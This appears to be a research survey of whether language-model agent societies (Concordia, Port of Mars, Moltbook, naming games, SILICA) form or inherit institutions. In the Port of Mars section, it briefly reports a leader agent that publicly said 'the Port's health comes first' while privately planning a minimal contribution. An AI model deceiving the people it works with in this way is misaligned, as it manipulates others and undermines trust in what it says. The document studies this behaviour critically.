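Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, borrowed the game master from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player narrates the world for the others. An agent might submit the action "Alex makes breakfast". The game master combines this with a description of the current state of the world and writes an event statement, which gives the outcome. With a for the attempted action, z for the descriptions of the world, f for the code that turns them into a prompt and p for the language model's probabilities over possible replies, the event e is:

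e ~ p( · | f(z), a)

The symbol ~ means that the program draws e at random from those probabilities, so the same action in the same world can turn out differently in another run. The event then enters the game master's memory and influences later events.

The experimenter can also choose "grounded variables", such as money or votes, for ordinary code to track. The code can, for example, stop an agent from paying more money than it has.

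Suppose that in a village like this, Alice announces she is opening a court. Bob has 12 coins, and a neighbour accuses him of taking a fishing net.

1. Alice submits the action "Alice fines Bob 5 coins for taking the net."
2. The game master has to decide whether the villagers treat the fine as binding. Nothing in the description of the village settles this, so the model relies on what it learned about courts in training.
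3. It writes an event. "Bob pays while the villagers look on" and "Bob laughs and walks away" both fit the story so far.
4. The code updates Bob's coins to 7 in the first case and leaves them at 12 in the second.
5. The event enters the memory. If Bob paid, the next defendant faces a court that people have obeyed before, and the game master will probably let it succeed again.

The code guarantees only that Bob has 5 coins to lose. The game master determines whether the court works, and because it is a model trained on many stories about courts, it may well describe a working one even if no agent in the village would have obeyed or enforced its rulings.

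A more careful experimenter would let Bob choose his own response. But if Bob refuses and Alice sends two neighbours to seize the coins, the game master still decides whether they succeed. Concordia also allows the experimenter to write the seizure in code, which would make the village resemble Rehm's lake, where the program enforces the laws. An easier check would be to keep the same agents and change the model that plays the game master. If the court collected its fines under one game master but not another, we would learn very little about the villagers, because the outcome would depend on the choice of game master.

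Vezhnevets and colleagues leave the emergence of rules to future work. They suggest using Concordia to study gold-rush California and medieval Iceland, which other scholars have used to argue that legal order can arise without central enforcement. Both cases are well documented, so the language models behind the agents and the game master may have been trained on accounts of how they turned out. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of contamination is an unsolved problem and mention one common remedy, disguising the story while keeping the incentives the same.

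### A contest for cooperative agents

A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, tested how well Concordia agents cooperate with strangers. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, according to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so teams could compete only through the code around it. The teams did not know which scenarios their agents would face.

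Two of the five environments involve something like an institution. In State Formation, the elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and must keep to it while satisfying their own villagers. In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to join a strike that raises wages only if enough of them take part. The other three cover haggling, choosing a pub with friends and a reality show made up of short games.

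Each agent played in some groups where copies of it formed the majority and in others where it was a visitor among agents with a different strategy. Being a visitor is closer to joining an existing institution, because the newcomer has to work out what the others expect.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible score in a scenario (0) to the highest (1). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent". Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

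This suggests that the agents were poor at upholding norms, but in the organisers' description of the environments, only the reality show has the convention-following label, so the lower score may reflect something else that makes that game hard. Smith and colleagues also report that Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply, and that several teams' agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. Results from a model this small are weak evidence of what current models can do. The designers had also decided beforehand which strategies counted as cooperative, so the villages in State Formation could accept an alliance or fail to, but they did not have to come up with the idea themselves.

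### Leaders on Mars

Port of Mars is a game with fixed rules, which leave much less for a narrator to decide. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, chose it partly because little had been written about it, which reduces the risk that the models had already seen it in training. Five settlers share a habitat that wears out. In each of nine rounds they hold a meeting, then divide their time between repairing the habitat and gathering resources that earn them points. Random events cause damage, and more of them occur as the habitat deteriorates. Some cards, called "dirty", give a player points but harm the habitat. If the habitat fails, everyone loses all their points.

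All five players ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers gave each a different social value orientation, as in AgentElect, with angles from −15 degrees (competitive) to 60 degrees (altruistic). The competitive player spent about 3 blocks of time a round on repairs and averaged 10 points, while the altruist spent about 7 and averaged 4.

The settlement survived in 81 per cent of games with meetings and 71 per cent without them. Three of the five players, including the most competitive one, spent significantly more on repairs when the group could talk. As in GovSim, talking affected behaviour, but the result doesn't show whether the players were keeping an agreement or had just been reminded that the habitat mattered.

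The researchers then made one player the leader and varied who knew about it. They conclude that announcing the leader to everyone gave the best chance of survival. They don't state the average survival rates, but these follow from the totals they report, and comparing them with the leaderless games makes leadership look much less useful:

| Leadership | Settlements that survived |
|---|---|
| No leader | 81% |
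| Everyone knows who leads | 83% |
| Only the leader is told | 67% |
| Everyone except the leader is told | 67% |

An announced leader was hardly better than none, and the other two arrangements were worse. Survival also tended to fall as the leader became more altruistic, whereas in AgentElect the groups with prosocial and altruistic leaders lasted longest. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders talk others into doing the repairs. In one game, the competitive leader told the group that "the Port's health comes first" and then privately planned to contribute a minimal amount. An altruist already contributes nearly all it can, so making it the leader adds little. In AgentElect, by contrast, the leader also announced a catch for everyone, so an honest leader could be useful.

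### Norms as learned appropriateness

Slumbers and colleagues also gave agents the descriptions of four cultural groups from an earlier study of people playing the game. Ranked by how often they used dirty cards, the agent groups came out in the same order as the human groups. But the human groups all spent about the same on repairs, while average spending in the agent groups ranged from 13 to 34 blocks, with the community-minded groups spending far more than the others. The agents seem to have acted out their descriptions more faithfully than people with those values do.

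One would expect this if agents behave as Vezhnevets and colleagues describe. Their account draws on the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as though they had assessed the situation and their place in it, and then done what someone like them normally does there.

March and Olsen call this the logic of appropriateness and contrast it with the logic of consequences, in which people compare the results of different actions. Under the logic of appropriateness, an agent can follow a norm because it has learned what fits the situation. The norm may be an explicit rule in the agent's memory, or it may exist only in the model's trained weights, much as people can avoid obscenity without being able to define it.

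If this is right, an agent doesn't need to discover institutions. An agent whose prompt places it at a town meeting can follow the usual practice of proposing rules and voting on them, and a group of such agents could set up a convincing parliament in minutes. The fourth condition for an institution would also be harder to meet, because an agent may pay a fine simply because defendants do, without relying on anyone else to obey or enforce the court's orders.

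People also follow many rules out of habit, so learned appropriateness doesn't disqualify an institution. But learned appropriateness cannot explain everything language-model agents do, because some have responded to consequences. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o1-mini kept its tokens and gave as its reason that nobody in its group could punish it, and Rehm's agents became more willing to accept their own removal when food was scarce. Vezhnevets and colleagues were writing in 2023, before models were trained to reason at length, and their account probably fits best where the choice has few consequences.

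### Moltbook and the claim of instant institutions

What an agent writes on Moltbook has very little consequence. The forum works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities called submolts. People can post only through agents, which they run on their own computers with a program called OpenClaw. Every half hour, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook with steps such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

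*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studies the first nine days of data, in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It claims that the agents "spontaneously develop the same social institutions that human societies build", and that this took three to five days.

The claim rests on a search of all the posts and comments for words associated with ten categories. The researchers found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of economy and 19,988 of religion. If each mention is a separate post or comment, about a fifth of everything on the forum mentioned governance. But a proposed law, a joke about parliament and a complaint that the forum has no government could all count equally as mentions of governance.

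They also describe three phases. Agents first talked about identity, then increasingly about governance and the economy. From the fifth day they call the society "stable", with 33 per cent of content about governance and 37 per cent about the economy. Over roughly the same period the forum grew from 149 agents to more than 27,000, so the change in topics may mainly reflect the arrival of new agents. A steady share of posts about governance also doesn't show that the agents had a stable government.

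Zhang and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence against the claim. Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, 88.8 per cent of comments replied to the original post rather than another comment, and 47.3 per cent of submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation. They call this an "illusion of sociality" and leave open whether the agents share beliefs or reproduce patterns from their training data.

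### Form, function and the forum's own instructions

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 40 days of data covering 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Reciprocity was 3.3 per cent, against 22 to 60 per cent on similar human platforms, and 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. Agents could show disapproval by downvoting, but only 1,084 comments received even one downvote.

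They also identified six changes in 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and examined how activity changed after each one. Content filters and limits on how often agents could post had immediate effects. Advice, for example to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist.

No comparison group kept the old instructions, so other events could explain part of any one shift. For example, daily posting halved after a checklist redesign at the start of March, but activity had already begun to fall from its launch peak. Still, the pattern across several changes is better evidence that rules affected the agents' behavior than any count of how often they discussed governance. However, the company wrote the rules without the agents' involvement.

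Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether taking part in Moltbook changes an agent. They defined socialization as a change in an agent's observable behavior caused by lasting interaction with an AI-only society, beyond any change that would have happened anyway. They converted every post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings. They then compared the average post on different days, and individual posts with one another.

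One measure can be high while the other is low. If agents write equally about ten unrelated topics every day, the average post is identical from day to day, giving a similarity of 1, but two posts chosen at random share a topic only a tenth of the time, giving an average similarity of 0.1. Moltbook was roughly like this, in that the daily average soon stabilized while individual posts remained varied. The researchers also found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and that no lasting leaders emerged.

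Similarity between posts is a weak test for institutions, because people who obey the same traffic laws still talk about different things. The finding that agents ignored feedback matters more, because informal norms work through approval and blame, which can't change the behaviour of an agent that doesn't respond to them.

### Complaints about spam

The best evidence for norms on Moltbook comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study that followed 148,000 agents for a month. The researchers grouped similar posts within each of 189 submolts and used a language model to judge whether each group showed a clear norm. The model identified at least one such norm in 130 submolts (68.8 per cent).

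The researchers checked the model's judgement using posts that "minted" a digital token called mbc-20. These posts all contain the same snippet of code, so a text search can identify them. The model's descriptions matched the search results almost perfectly. This shows that the model can recognise a repeated format, but also that it would count thousands of near-identical posts from automated accounts as a "norm", whether or not any agent thought it ought to post that way.

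Those posts made up 57.2 per cent of all posts in the data, and 96 per cent of the posts on 9 February. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing them in submolts that had nothing to do with tokens. Of these, 305 were complaints, in which agents blamed others for breaking an unwritten rule. Some of the complaints appeared in submolts that the spam had never reached.

Feng and colleagues treat this as enforcement, but a complaint enforces a norm only if it affects somebody's conduct. There were few complaints compared with the roughly 600,000 token posts, and the study does not show that they made any agent stop. To test this, one could check whether agents that received a complaint later posted less spam in that submolt than similar agents that did not.

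### How many agents, and how many people?

Humans may have directed some of the agents' behaviour, which makes all these findings harder to interpret. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The forum had no way to verify that an agent was acting on its own. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or numbered variants of one name, in 13.7 per cent of agents.

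Activity also peaked during North American and European business hours. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people run most agents interactively. The peak could also occur because OpenClaw runs on owners' computers, which they may switch off at night. Either way, when an agent posts a constitution, readers cannot tell whether its owner asked for one.

De Marzo and colleagues have the longest record, covering eight months to October 2026 and about 185,000 agents that posted or commented. They found that Moltbook shares several statistical patterns with human forums, such as a few posts attracting most of the discussion and interest in a post fading at about the same rate as on Twitter. Discussions were less flat than the other studies suggest. Only 13.2 per cent of those with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments, though even long discussions rarely went more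 than seven levels deep. These patterns describe how agents distribute their attention, and would look much the same whether or not the forum had a government. The number of active agents per week has also fallen by more than 90 per cent from its peak of about 124,000.

### Crustafarianism and the missing government

The best-known institution on Moltbook is Crustafarianism, a religion with a lobster god called Lorb, five tenets and a theology in which consciousness is a kind of moulting. In Zhang and colleagues' data it had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, or about one agent in 500. The imagery follows the names Moltbook and OpenClaw, so agents or their owners had an obvious source for it.

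Zhang and colleagues name no council, court or election in their discussion of governance that could be put through the four-part test, so the table uses the two closest candidates, the norm against token spam and the forum's own limit on posting.

| Condition | Crustafarianism | Norm against token spam | Posting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members share the rule | 51 subscribe, but they may not accept the tenets | Some agents clearly do | Yes, it applies to every agent |
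| It lasts | The written tenets do, at least for some days | Unclear | Yes, until the company changes it |
| It changes behaviour | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, immediately |
| Members expect compliance or enforcement | No evidence | Agents blame offenders, with unknown effect | The software enforces it |

Only the supplied rule clearly meets the first three conditions, and automatic enforcement makes the fourth hard to judge, as it does for Rehm's laws. Crustafarianism could still turn out to be an institution in a small way. It teaches that agents survive through backups of their memory files, so one test is whether subscribers back up those files more often after joining than before.

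Researchers can use word counts to measure how often agents discuss government, to see when the subject became popular, and to find rules worth studying. To show that a rule is an institution, they also need its text, a list of the agents it covers, and a record of what those agents did before and after adopting it and how they treated anyone who broke it.

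## Whether the rules are inherited or invented

Some rules in these simulations have an obvious source. In Emergence World, for example, one character's role description called for the inaction tax. The source of other rules is not obvious. The agent at Rehm's lake that proposed removing the newest members first may have taken that rule from human workplaces, or the group may have arrived at it during the game.

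### Prompt, training data and interaction

An experimenter can supply a rule through the prompt or a menu, sometimes by accident, as may have happened with the worked example in GovSim. An agent can also bring a rule from its training. Or a rule can arise from interaction, in which case it depends on what the agents did to one another or what happened to their shared resource, and no agent would have produced it at the outset.

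Transcripts are a poor guide to whether agents inherited a rule or invented it. Li and Tao (2026) point out in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a model can speak convincingly in a role while making decisions that no person in that role would make. To find out where a rule came from, the experimenter has to change something and see whether the rule changes too.

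| Suspected source | What to change | What would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or menu | Reword the prompt, or remove or reorder the options | The rule changes or disappears |
| Training data | Change the payoffs so that the familiar rule no longer pays | The agents follow the familiar rule anyway |
| Interaction | Rerun the same agents with different partners or early events | The group settles on a different rule |

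A rule counts as an invention here if it has no close human precedent and it changes outcomes. A catch quota that saves a lake's fish does not qualify, because quotas are old, and neither does a new but nonsensical law that has no effect. A rule also does not qualify just because it arose through interaction. Two people who habitually meet at a certain café have made their own convention, but people have always made conventions of that kind.

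### The naming game

The best-known dispute over where agents' rules come from concerns a game that has no laws. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies groups of 24 agents that choose from ten letters. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each names a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain points; otherwise, both lose points. Each agent sees the results of its last five games. Its prompt describes a single opponent, so it cannot tell that it belongs to a group or that its partner keeps changing.

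The groups nevertheless ended up with every agent naming the same letter, and so did groups of 200. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which most of them preferred before playing, so that convention came from training. With ten letters and no A, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference on their first move, yet their groups still settled on some letters more often than others.

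A version with only two letters shows how this can happen. After a match, agents almost always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. On the third move, however, they favoured M. After one particular pair of mismatches, they chose M 84.8 per cent of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Agents therefore matched on M more often, which led more of them to use it.

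Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and say that it can appear when individual agents have none. But they showed only that an agent's first move is unbiased. An experimenter could probably find the preference for M in a single agent by giving it an invented history of two mismatches. The preference may well come from training, with interaction supplying the histories that bring it out.

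Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the matched one after a success, which makes another match on that name more likely whatever the model does. They also suspect that the models already know the game. They gave its description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. If the models do know the game, an observer could not tell whether the agents were discovering a convention or reproducing a known result.

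This problem predates language-model agents. Larooij and Törnberg note that when any agent-based model reproduces a social pattern, it shows one mechanism that could cause the pattern, but several others might also cause it.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers defend the rule about matched names as a standard part of the game. They also asked each model whether it was facing one player or a whole population, and every model answered one player. An agent that believed this and followed the textbook strategy would keep using the first letter that worked permanently. Different pairs would then settle on different letters, which would hinder agreement across the group.

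Their strongest evidence comes from groups that had already agreed on a letter. When the researchers added agents that always named a different letter, the others switched once this minority was large enough. Some Llama 3.1 groups dropped their letter without any such minority. If the agents had only been acting out a story in which everyone converges, they should have kept their letter.

The reply is convincing about which letter wins, but less so about the habit that makes agreement possible, because repeating a success and dropping a failure is close to the strategy the models produce when prompted for one. All three sources seem to contribute in the naming game. The prompt rewards matching, training probably supplies the habit, and the history of play helps select the letter.

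Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing agents on a new game that no model can have read about. They concede that this is hard, because the researcher would also need a sound theory of how people behave in it. It is easier to keep a familiar game and change which actions it rewards.

### Twelve models against human results

Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using a set of experiments called SILICA to run twelve open-weight models through games for which human results exist. The full record has 9,115 runs. Some change the payoffs, and others keep the rules but change how the prompt presents them.

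| Measure | Human result | Models that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Public-goods contribution, first round | 50% of the endowment | 8 of 11 |
| Public-goods contribution, tenth round | 15% of the endowment | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Offer when splitting a sum that the other player can refuse | 40% of the sum | 1 of 12 |
| Gift when the other player cannot refuse | 28% of the sum | 0 of 12 |
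| Group settles on a name | Always | 10 of 12 |

The agents often behave like people at first and then diverge. In public-goods games, people's contributions usually fall over the rounds, but seven of the eleven models ended up contributing more than they did at first. Three did not change, and the only one that declined had started at 15 per cent. Contributions from a simple rule-based player that matches what others give fell from 48 to 7 per cent, much closer to the human pattern. Even the similarity in the first round may mean little, because a model that gave half its money for no particular reason would also match people.

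In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people contributed more when they could punish one another. In SILICA, punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allow a comparison, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. The models that spent most on punishing also had the largest falls in contributions. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. However, falling contributions could also have provoked more punishment.

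These results count against the simplest version of the contamination argument. The decline in contributions and the benefit of punishment are among the best-known findings in experimental economics, so agents reciting them would have reproduced both. The agents seem to have inherited the practice of punishing but not the effect it has among people. This does not count as invention either, because the experimenter supplied the fines and the fines made several groups worse off.

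### When refusing pays

Changing a game's payoffs is a more direct test of memory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing, yet people often turn down offers below about a third of the points. Bin Tareaf changed the game so that the responder received 40 points for refusing. The responder then earns the most by refusing anything under 40 and accepting anything over it. He gave each model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both sets of payoffs.

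| What happened to the highest offer the model would refuse | Models |
|---|---|
| It moved to where the new payoffs put it | 1 |
| It moved up, but not to the right place | 2 |
| It moved down, though refusing had become more attractive | 2 |
| It stayed where it was | 3 |
| It appeared only under the new payoffs, near the human threshold | 1 |
| The model had no clear threshold under the new payoffs | 3 |

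Only R1-Distill adapted correctly, and it was the only model in the set trained for reasoning. Qwen3-32B seems the most likely to have relied on memory. It refused offers up to 30, roughly as people do, but accepted 33 and 37 when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, so it was following neither the payoffs nor the human example.

The classification is a little too strict in places. It counts Qwen2.5-7B as missing the right threshold because the model ended at 40, but accepting and refusing yield the same payoff at 40 points.

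In another altered game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earned the most points in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is standard advice for the ordinary game because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Here it only lost the player points, so the model was probably following a remembered strategy.

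The prompts also had unintended effects. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85 to about 27 per cent. Describing Phi-3's persona in a table instead of a sentence cut the share of runs in which its groups settled on a name from 90 per cent to zero. But changes in presentation alone had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in content. A researcher who finds a norm in one model should still reorder the options before attributing the norm to the agents.

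All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and R1-Distill completed only part of the programme. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which may be better at working out what a situation rewards. In Rehm's experiments, extended reasoning made groups at the failing lake far more willing to pass the removals that were arithmetically necessary.

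### Ten names in a shuffled order

SILICA includes its own naming game, and the first results seemed to settle the dispute in favour of memory. In the five models with full records, the agents matched in all of their first twenty interactions, so they agreed before they could have learned anything from one another.

But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order, and they all picked the name at the top. Suppose each agent simply takes the first name on its list. With a common list, two agents are certain to match. If the program shuffles each agent's list separately, each name has a one in ten chance of being first on either list, so the chance of a match is

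10 × (1/10 × 1/10) = 1/10.

An agent with a favourite name would choose it wherever it stood. Shuffling therefore separates the two explanations:

| What each agent picks | Chance of a match, common list | Chance of a match, shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|
| The first name on the list | 1 | 1/10 |
| A favourite name they all share | 1 | 1 |
| Any name at random | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Bin Tareaf shuffled the lists for eight models. Seven still agreed in every run, though most took between 1.5 and 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long.

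He concludes that the agents share a preference for a name and not for a place on the list, because they still converged on the same name after the list was shuffled. But the delay suggests that position also mattered, since shuffling would have made no difference if the name alone had guided them.

The slowdown also understates how much changed. SILICA records a convention only after 50 interactions, so a group that agrees from the start registers at 50. The five models that had agreed instantly now registered at between 75 and 129, so they reached agreement after roughly 25 to 80 interactions. With 24 agents and two in each interaction, that is about two to seven turns of negotiation per agent, where before there had been none.

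Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided this problem by shuffling the letters for every agent at every interaction. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) ran a naming game in which each of 16 agents played only with three neighbours. As another check, it put the first-round question to agents without memories 2,000 times, and they chose almost evenly among the ten letters. This rules out a strong favourite at the start, but not one that appears only after a few mismatches, as M did.

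SILICA also has a version that rewards players for naming different things. This change did not reverse the finding, which Bin Tareaf counts as evidence of convention formation. But if groups kept agreeing when agreement lost them points, that looks more like following a script than forming a convention.

### Knowing the experiment and acting on it

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) reports an audit of 576 studies from across the field. Six recent models, given the studies' available instructions, correctly identified the experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases. A study failed the audit's test if at least half of the models recognised its purpose. Recognition was especially common in studies of public-goods games and shared resources, of which only 10.5 per cent passed, compared with 40 per cent of studies of norms, institutions and culture.

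The audit includes a warning that the problem is growing, because an earlier set of models recognised 50.8 per cent of experiments. But the earlier figure comes from a pilot of 39 papers, so the two results differ in the studies covered as well as the models tested.

The same six models classified 50.6 per cent of the instructions as steering agents towards a result. They agreed only moderately with human judges, partly because the models tended to count an assigned personality as steering. The figure is better evidence that steering is common than of exactly how common it is.

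Bin Tareaf asked his models whether they knew each game and found that their answers did not predict how they played. A model can therefore recognise an experiment without acting out its result, and recognition rates show only how many studies could be contaminated.

One of the audit's reproductions comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. In the original experiment, agents saw who was friends or enemies with whom and then revised their own relationships. Social balance theory, which includes the idea that an enemy's enemy is a friend, predicted 60.7 per cent of the resulting groups of three. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4 per cent. Agents in the original version often cited the theory in their reasoning, so their memory of it probably played a part. But the new version was also harder, because agents had to work out who their enemies'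 enemies were before they could side with them.

### What supplied rules do by themselves

Agents can also get credit for results that belong to the experimenter's rules. *Artificial Institutions*, a study from August 2026, measures how far those rules move outcomes when everything else stays fixed. Four buyers value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once per period. The best result pairs the three keenest buyers with the three cheapest sellers, for a total gain of

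(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120.

The agents trade under five sets of rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers choose, and a posted-bid market reverses the roles. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and accept a standing offer or make their own. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random and each side makes one proposal.

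| Trading rule | Share of the possible gain | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63.8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35.2% | GPT-5, 89.1% |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54.8% | GPT-5, 74.8% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51.1% | GPT-5, 85.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 81.0% |

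The best and worst rules differ by 32 percentage points, and the best and worst models, averaged over all five rules, differ by 24. How buyers and sellers split the gains also depended on the rule. Buyers took 83.7 per cent when sellers posted the prices and 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them.

Random pairing causes part of the shortfall in bargaining, because it sometimes matches a buyer who values the item at 50 with a seller whose cost is 85. Even if every pair that could gain from trading did so, bilateral bargaining would yield 101.25 of the possible 120 on average, or 84 per cent. A call market with honest bids would yield all of it. Roughly 16 percentage points of the shortfall therefore come from the pairing rule, and the remaining 28 from the agents' proposals.

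The experiment covers one small market with one set of values, so the exact gaps may not carry over. But it shows that prosperity doesn't prove that a society of agents governed itself well. To attribute an outcome to a rule that agents wrote, a researcher needs a comparison run with the same agents and interface but without that rule. Rehm included one in the lake simulation, but Emergence AI did not include one for its towns.

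### Where the agents' own rules came from

Few of the rules that agents have written have been tested in controlled experiments to determine their origin. They can still be roughly classified as inherited or invented from the prompts, the rules' wording and the history of each run.

| Rule | Likely main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 5–10% in *Project Sid* | Prompt | The anti-tax influencers' prompts contained the range |
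| Inaction tax in the Claude town | Prompt | Flora's role called for taxing inactivity |
| Falsifiability standard in the Claude town | Prompt | The supplied constitution already rejected untestable claims |
| Trust scores in the Claude town | Training data | No prompt was as close as credit scores and seller ratings |
| Progressive tax and support for the poor at Rehm's lake | Training data | Familiar policies, though the interface had to allow transfers |
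| Removing the newest members first | Training data | The usual human justification, in a group with no newcomers |
| Gupta and colleagues' villagers cutting their effort to 0.6 | Interaction with the lake | They first proposed full effort, then lowered it as the stock responded |

The last of these draws most on experience, but it only sets a new number within an existing kind of rule. The content of the others comes mainly from the researchers or from human practice. Agents did choose among these ideas and adapt them in ways an experimenter could not have predicted in detail.

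The best candidate for invention is probably the population law at Rehm's lake, which ties the number of members to what the lake can feed. People who share a pasture more often limit how many animals each household may graze than change the number of households. The law also had an effect, since a member was removed under it. But its parts, including carrying capacity and the order of dismissal, are familiar, and nobody reran that group without the law.

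Laws that postpone exile until a crisis are another candidate. In the three versions of the failing lake where agents voted, 34.1 per cent of proposals that postponed exile in this way passed, compared with 6.2 per cent of those that named a victim at once. Voters also responded to the food supply. In the ballot experiment, a deferred removal got 22.6 points less support than a harmless law when food was plentiful, but about the same support when the lake could not feed everyone.

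The law in that experiment, which suspends members who fall short in a crisis, also has a human precedent, since English parishes once sent poor newcomers back to the parish they came from. There is less precedent for a law that takes effect the moment the stock crosses a line, with no official to delay it or make an exception. That feature came from Rehm's interface, and any law written there would have it.

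No rule in these simulations clearly meets both parts of the definition. The population law comes closest, but the evidence for it comes from a single run.

### Human institutions are recombined too

The definition may seem stricter for agents than for people, since few human institutions would qualify if borrowing ruled them out. Legislators copy other countries' laws, and a new club usually starts from another club's rulebook. People also absorb research about themselves. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the predicted equilibrium in coordination games, and the sociologist Anthony Giddens's argument that the concepts of social science become part of the practices they describe.

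An inherited rule can pass the four-part test, and a new combination of old parts can count as an invention if the combination has no close precedent and makes a difference. The population law's formula, "half the capacity divided by seven", uses old arithmetic, but the law falls short mainly because the evidence for its effect is weak.

The objection does show that novelty is a poor measure of how well agents govern themselves. A village that copies its neighbour's fishing quota acts sensibly if the quota suits its own lake. It matters more whether agents can recognise when a borrowed rule doesn't suit their situation. Gupta and colleagues' villagers learned over many rounds that full effort was ruining them, but Qwen3-32B kept defecting in the last round after doing so no longer benefited it.

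Copies of one model also borrow rules differently than people do. Neighbouring villages have different histories and may try different rules, so a bad rule can fail in one place while a better one spreads from another. Agents with a shared prior may all choose the same rule at once. The groups of agents studied by Flint Ashery and colleagues did this with the letter A, where it was harmless.

A simulated fishery could test whether agents adapt the rules they inherit. The fish could be an invasive species that destroys the lake unless the group catches at least half of them every month. The usual remedy, a limit on each member's catch, would then ruin everyone, so the group would need a minimum instead. Agents that still voted for a limit would be repeating what they had read about fisheries, whereas setting a minimum and finding a way to make idle members fish would mean adapting an old idea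 to a situation that most stories about the commons leave out.

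## Whether AI systems would coordinate on human law

The agents in these simulations took most of their rules from human practice, and some writers expect future AI systems to do the same with law. They argue that AI systems from different companies that have to deal with one another will need common rules for property, contracts and damage, and that agreeing on one set matters more than which set it is. Because all of these systems learned a great deal about human law in training, and each can expect that the others did too, they would settle on human law even if none of them would have designed it that way.

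The idea of a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his view that people often solve coordination problems by choosing whatever stands out for reasons beyond the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone without having arranged a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. It is no better for meeting than many other places, but each person expects the other to think of it.

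### Law as a guide to when to punish

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) explains why a group without police or courts that can compel anyone would still want a shared law. In its model, two buyers pay a seller in advance every round, and the seller can save money by delivering something worse than it promised. The buyers can only respond by refusing to deal with the seller for a round.

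Suppose the price is 10, a proper delivery costs the seller 6, and the seller values next round's profit at 90 per cent of this round's.

| What happens | Seller's profit over two rounds |
|---|---|
| Both buyers receive proper deliveries | 15.2 |
| The seller cheats one buyer, who boycotts alone | 17.6 |
| The seller cheats one buyer, and both boycott | 14.0 |

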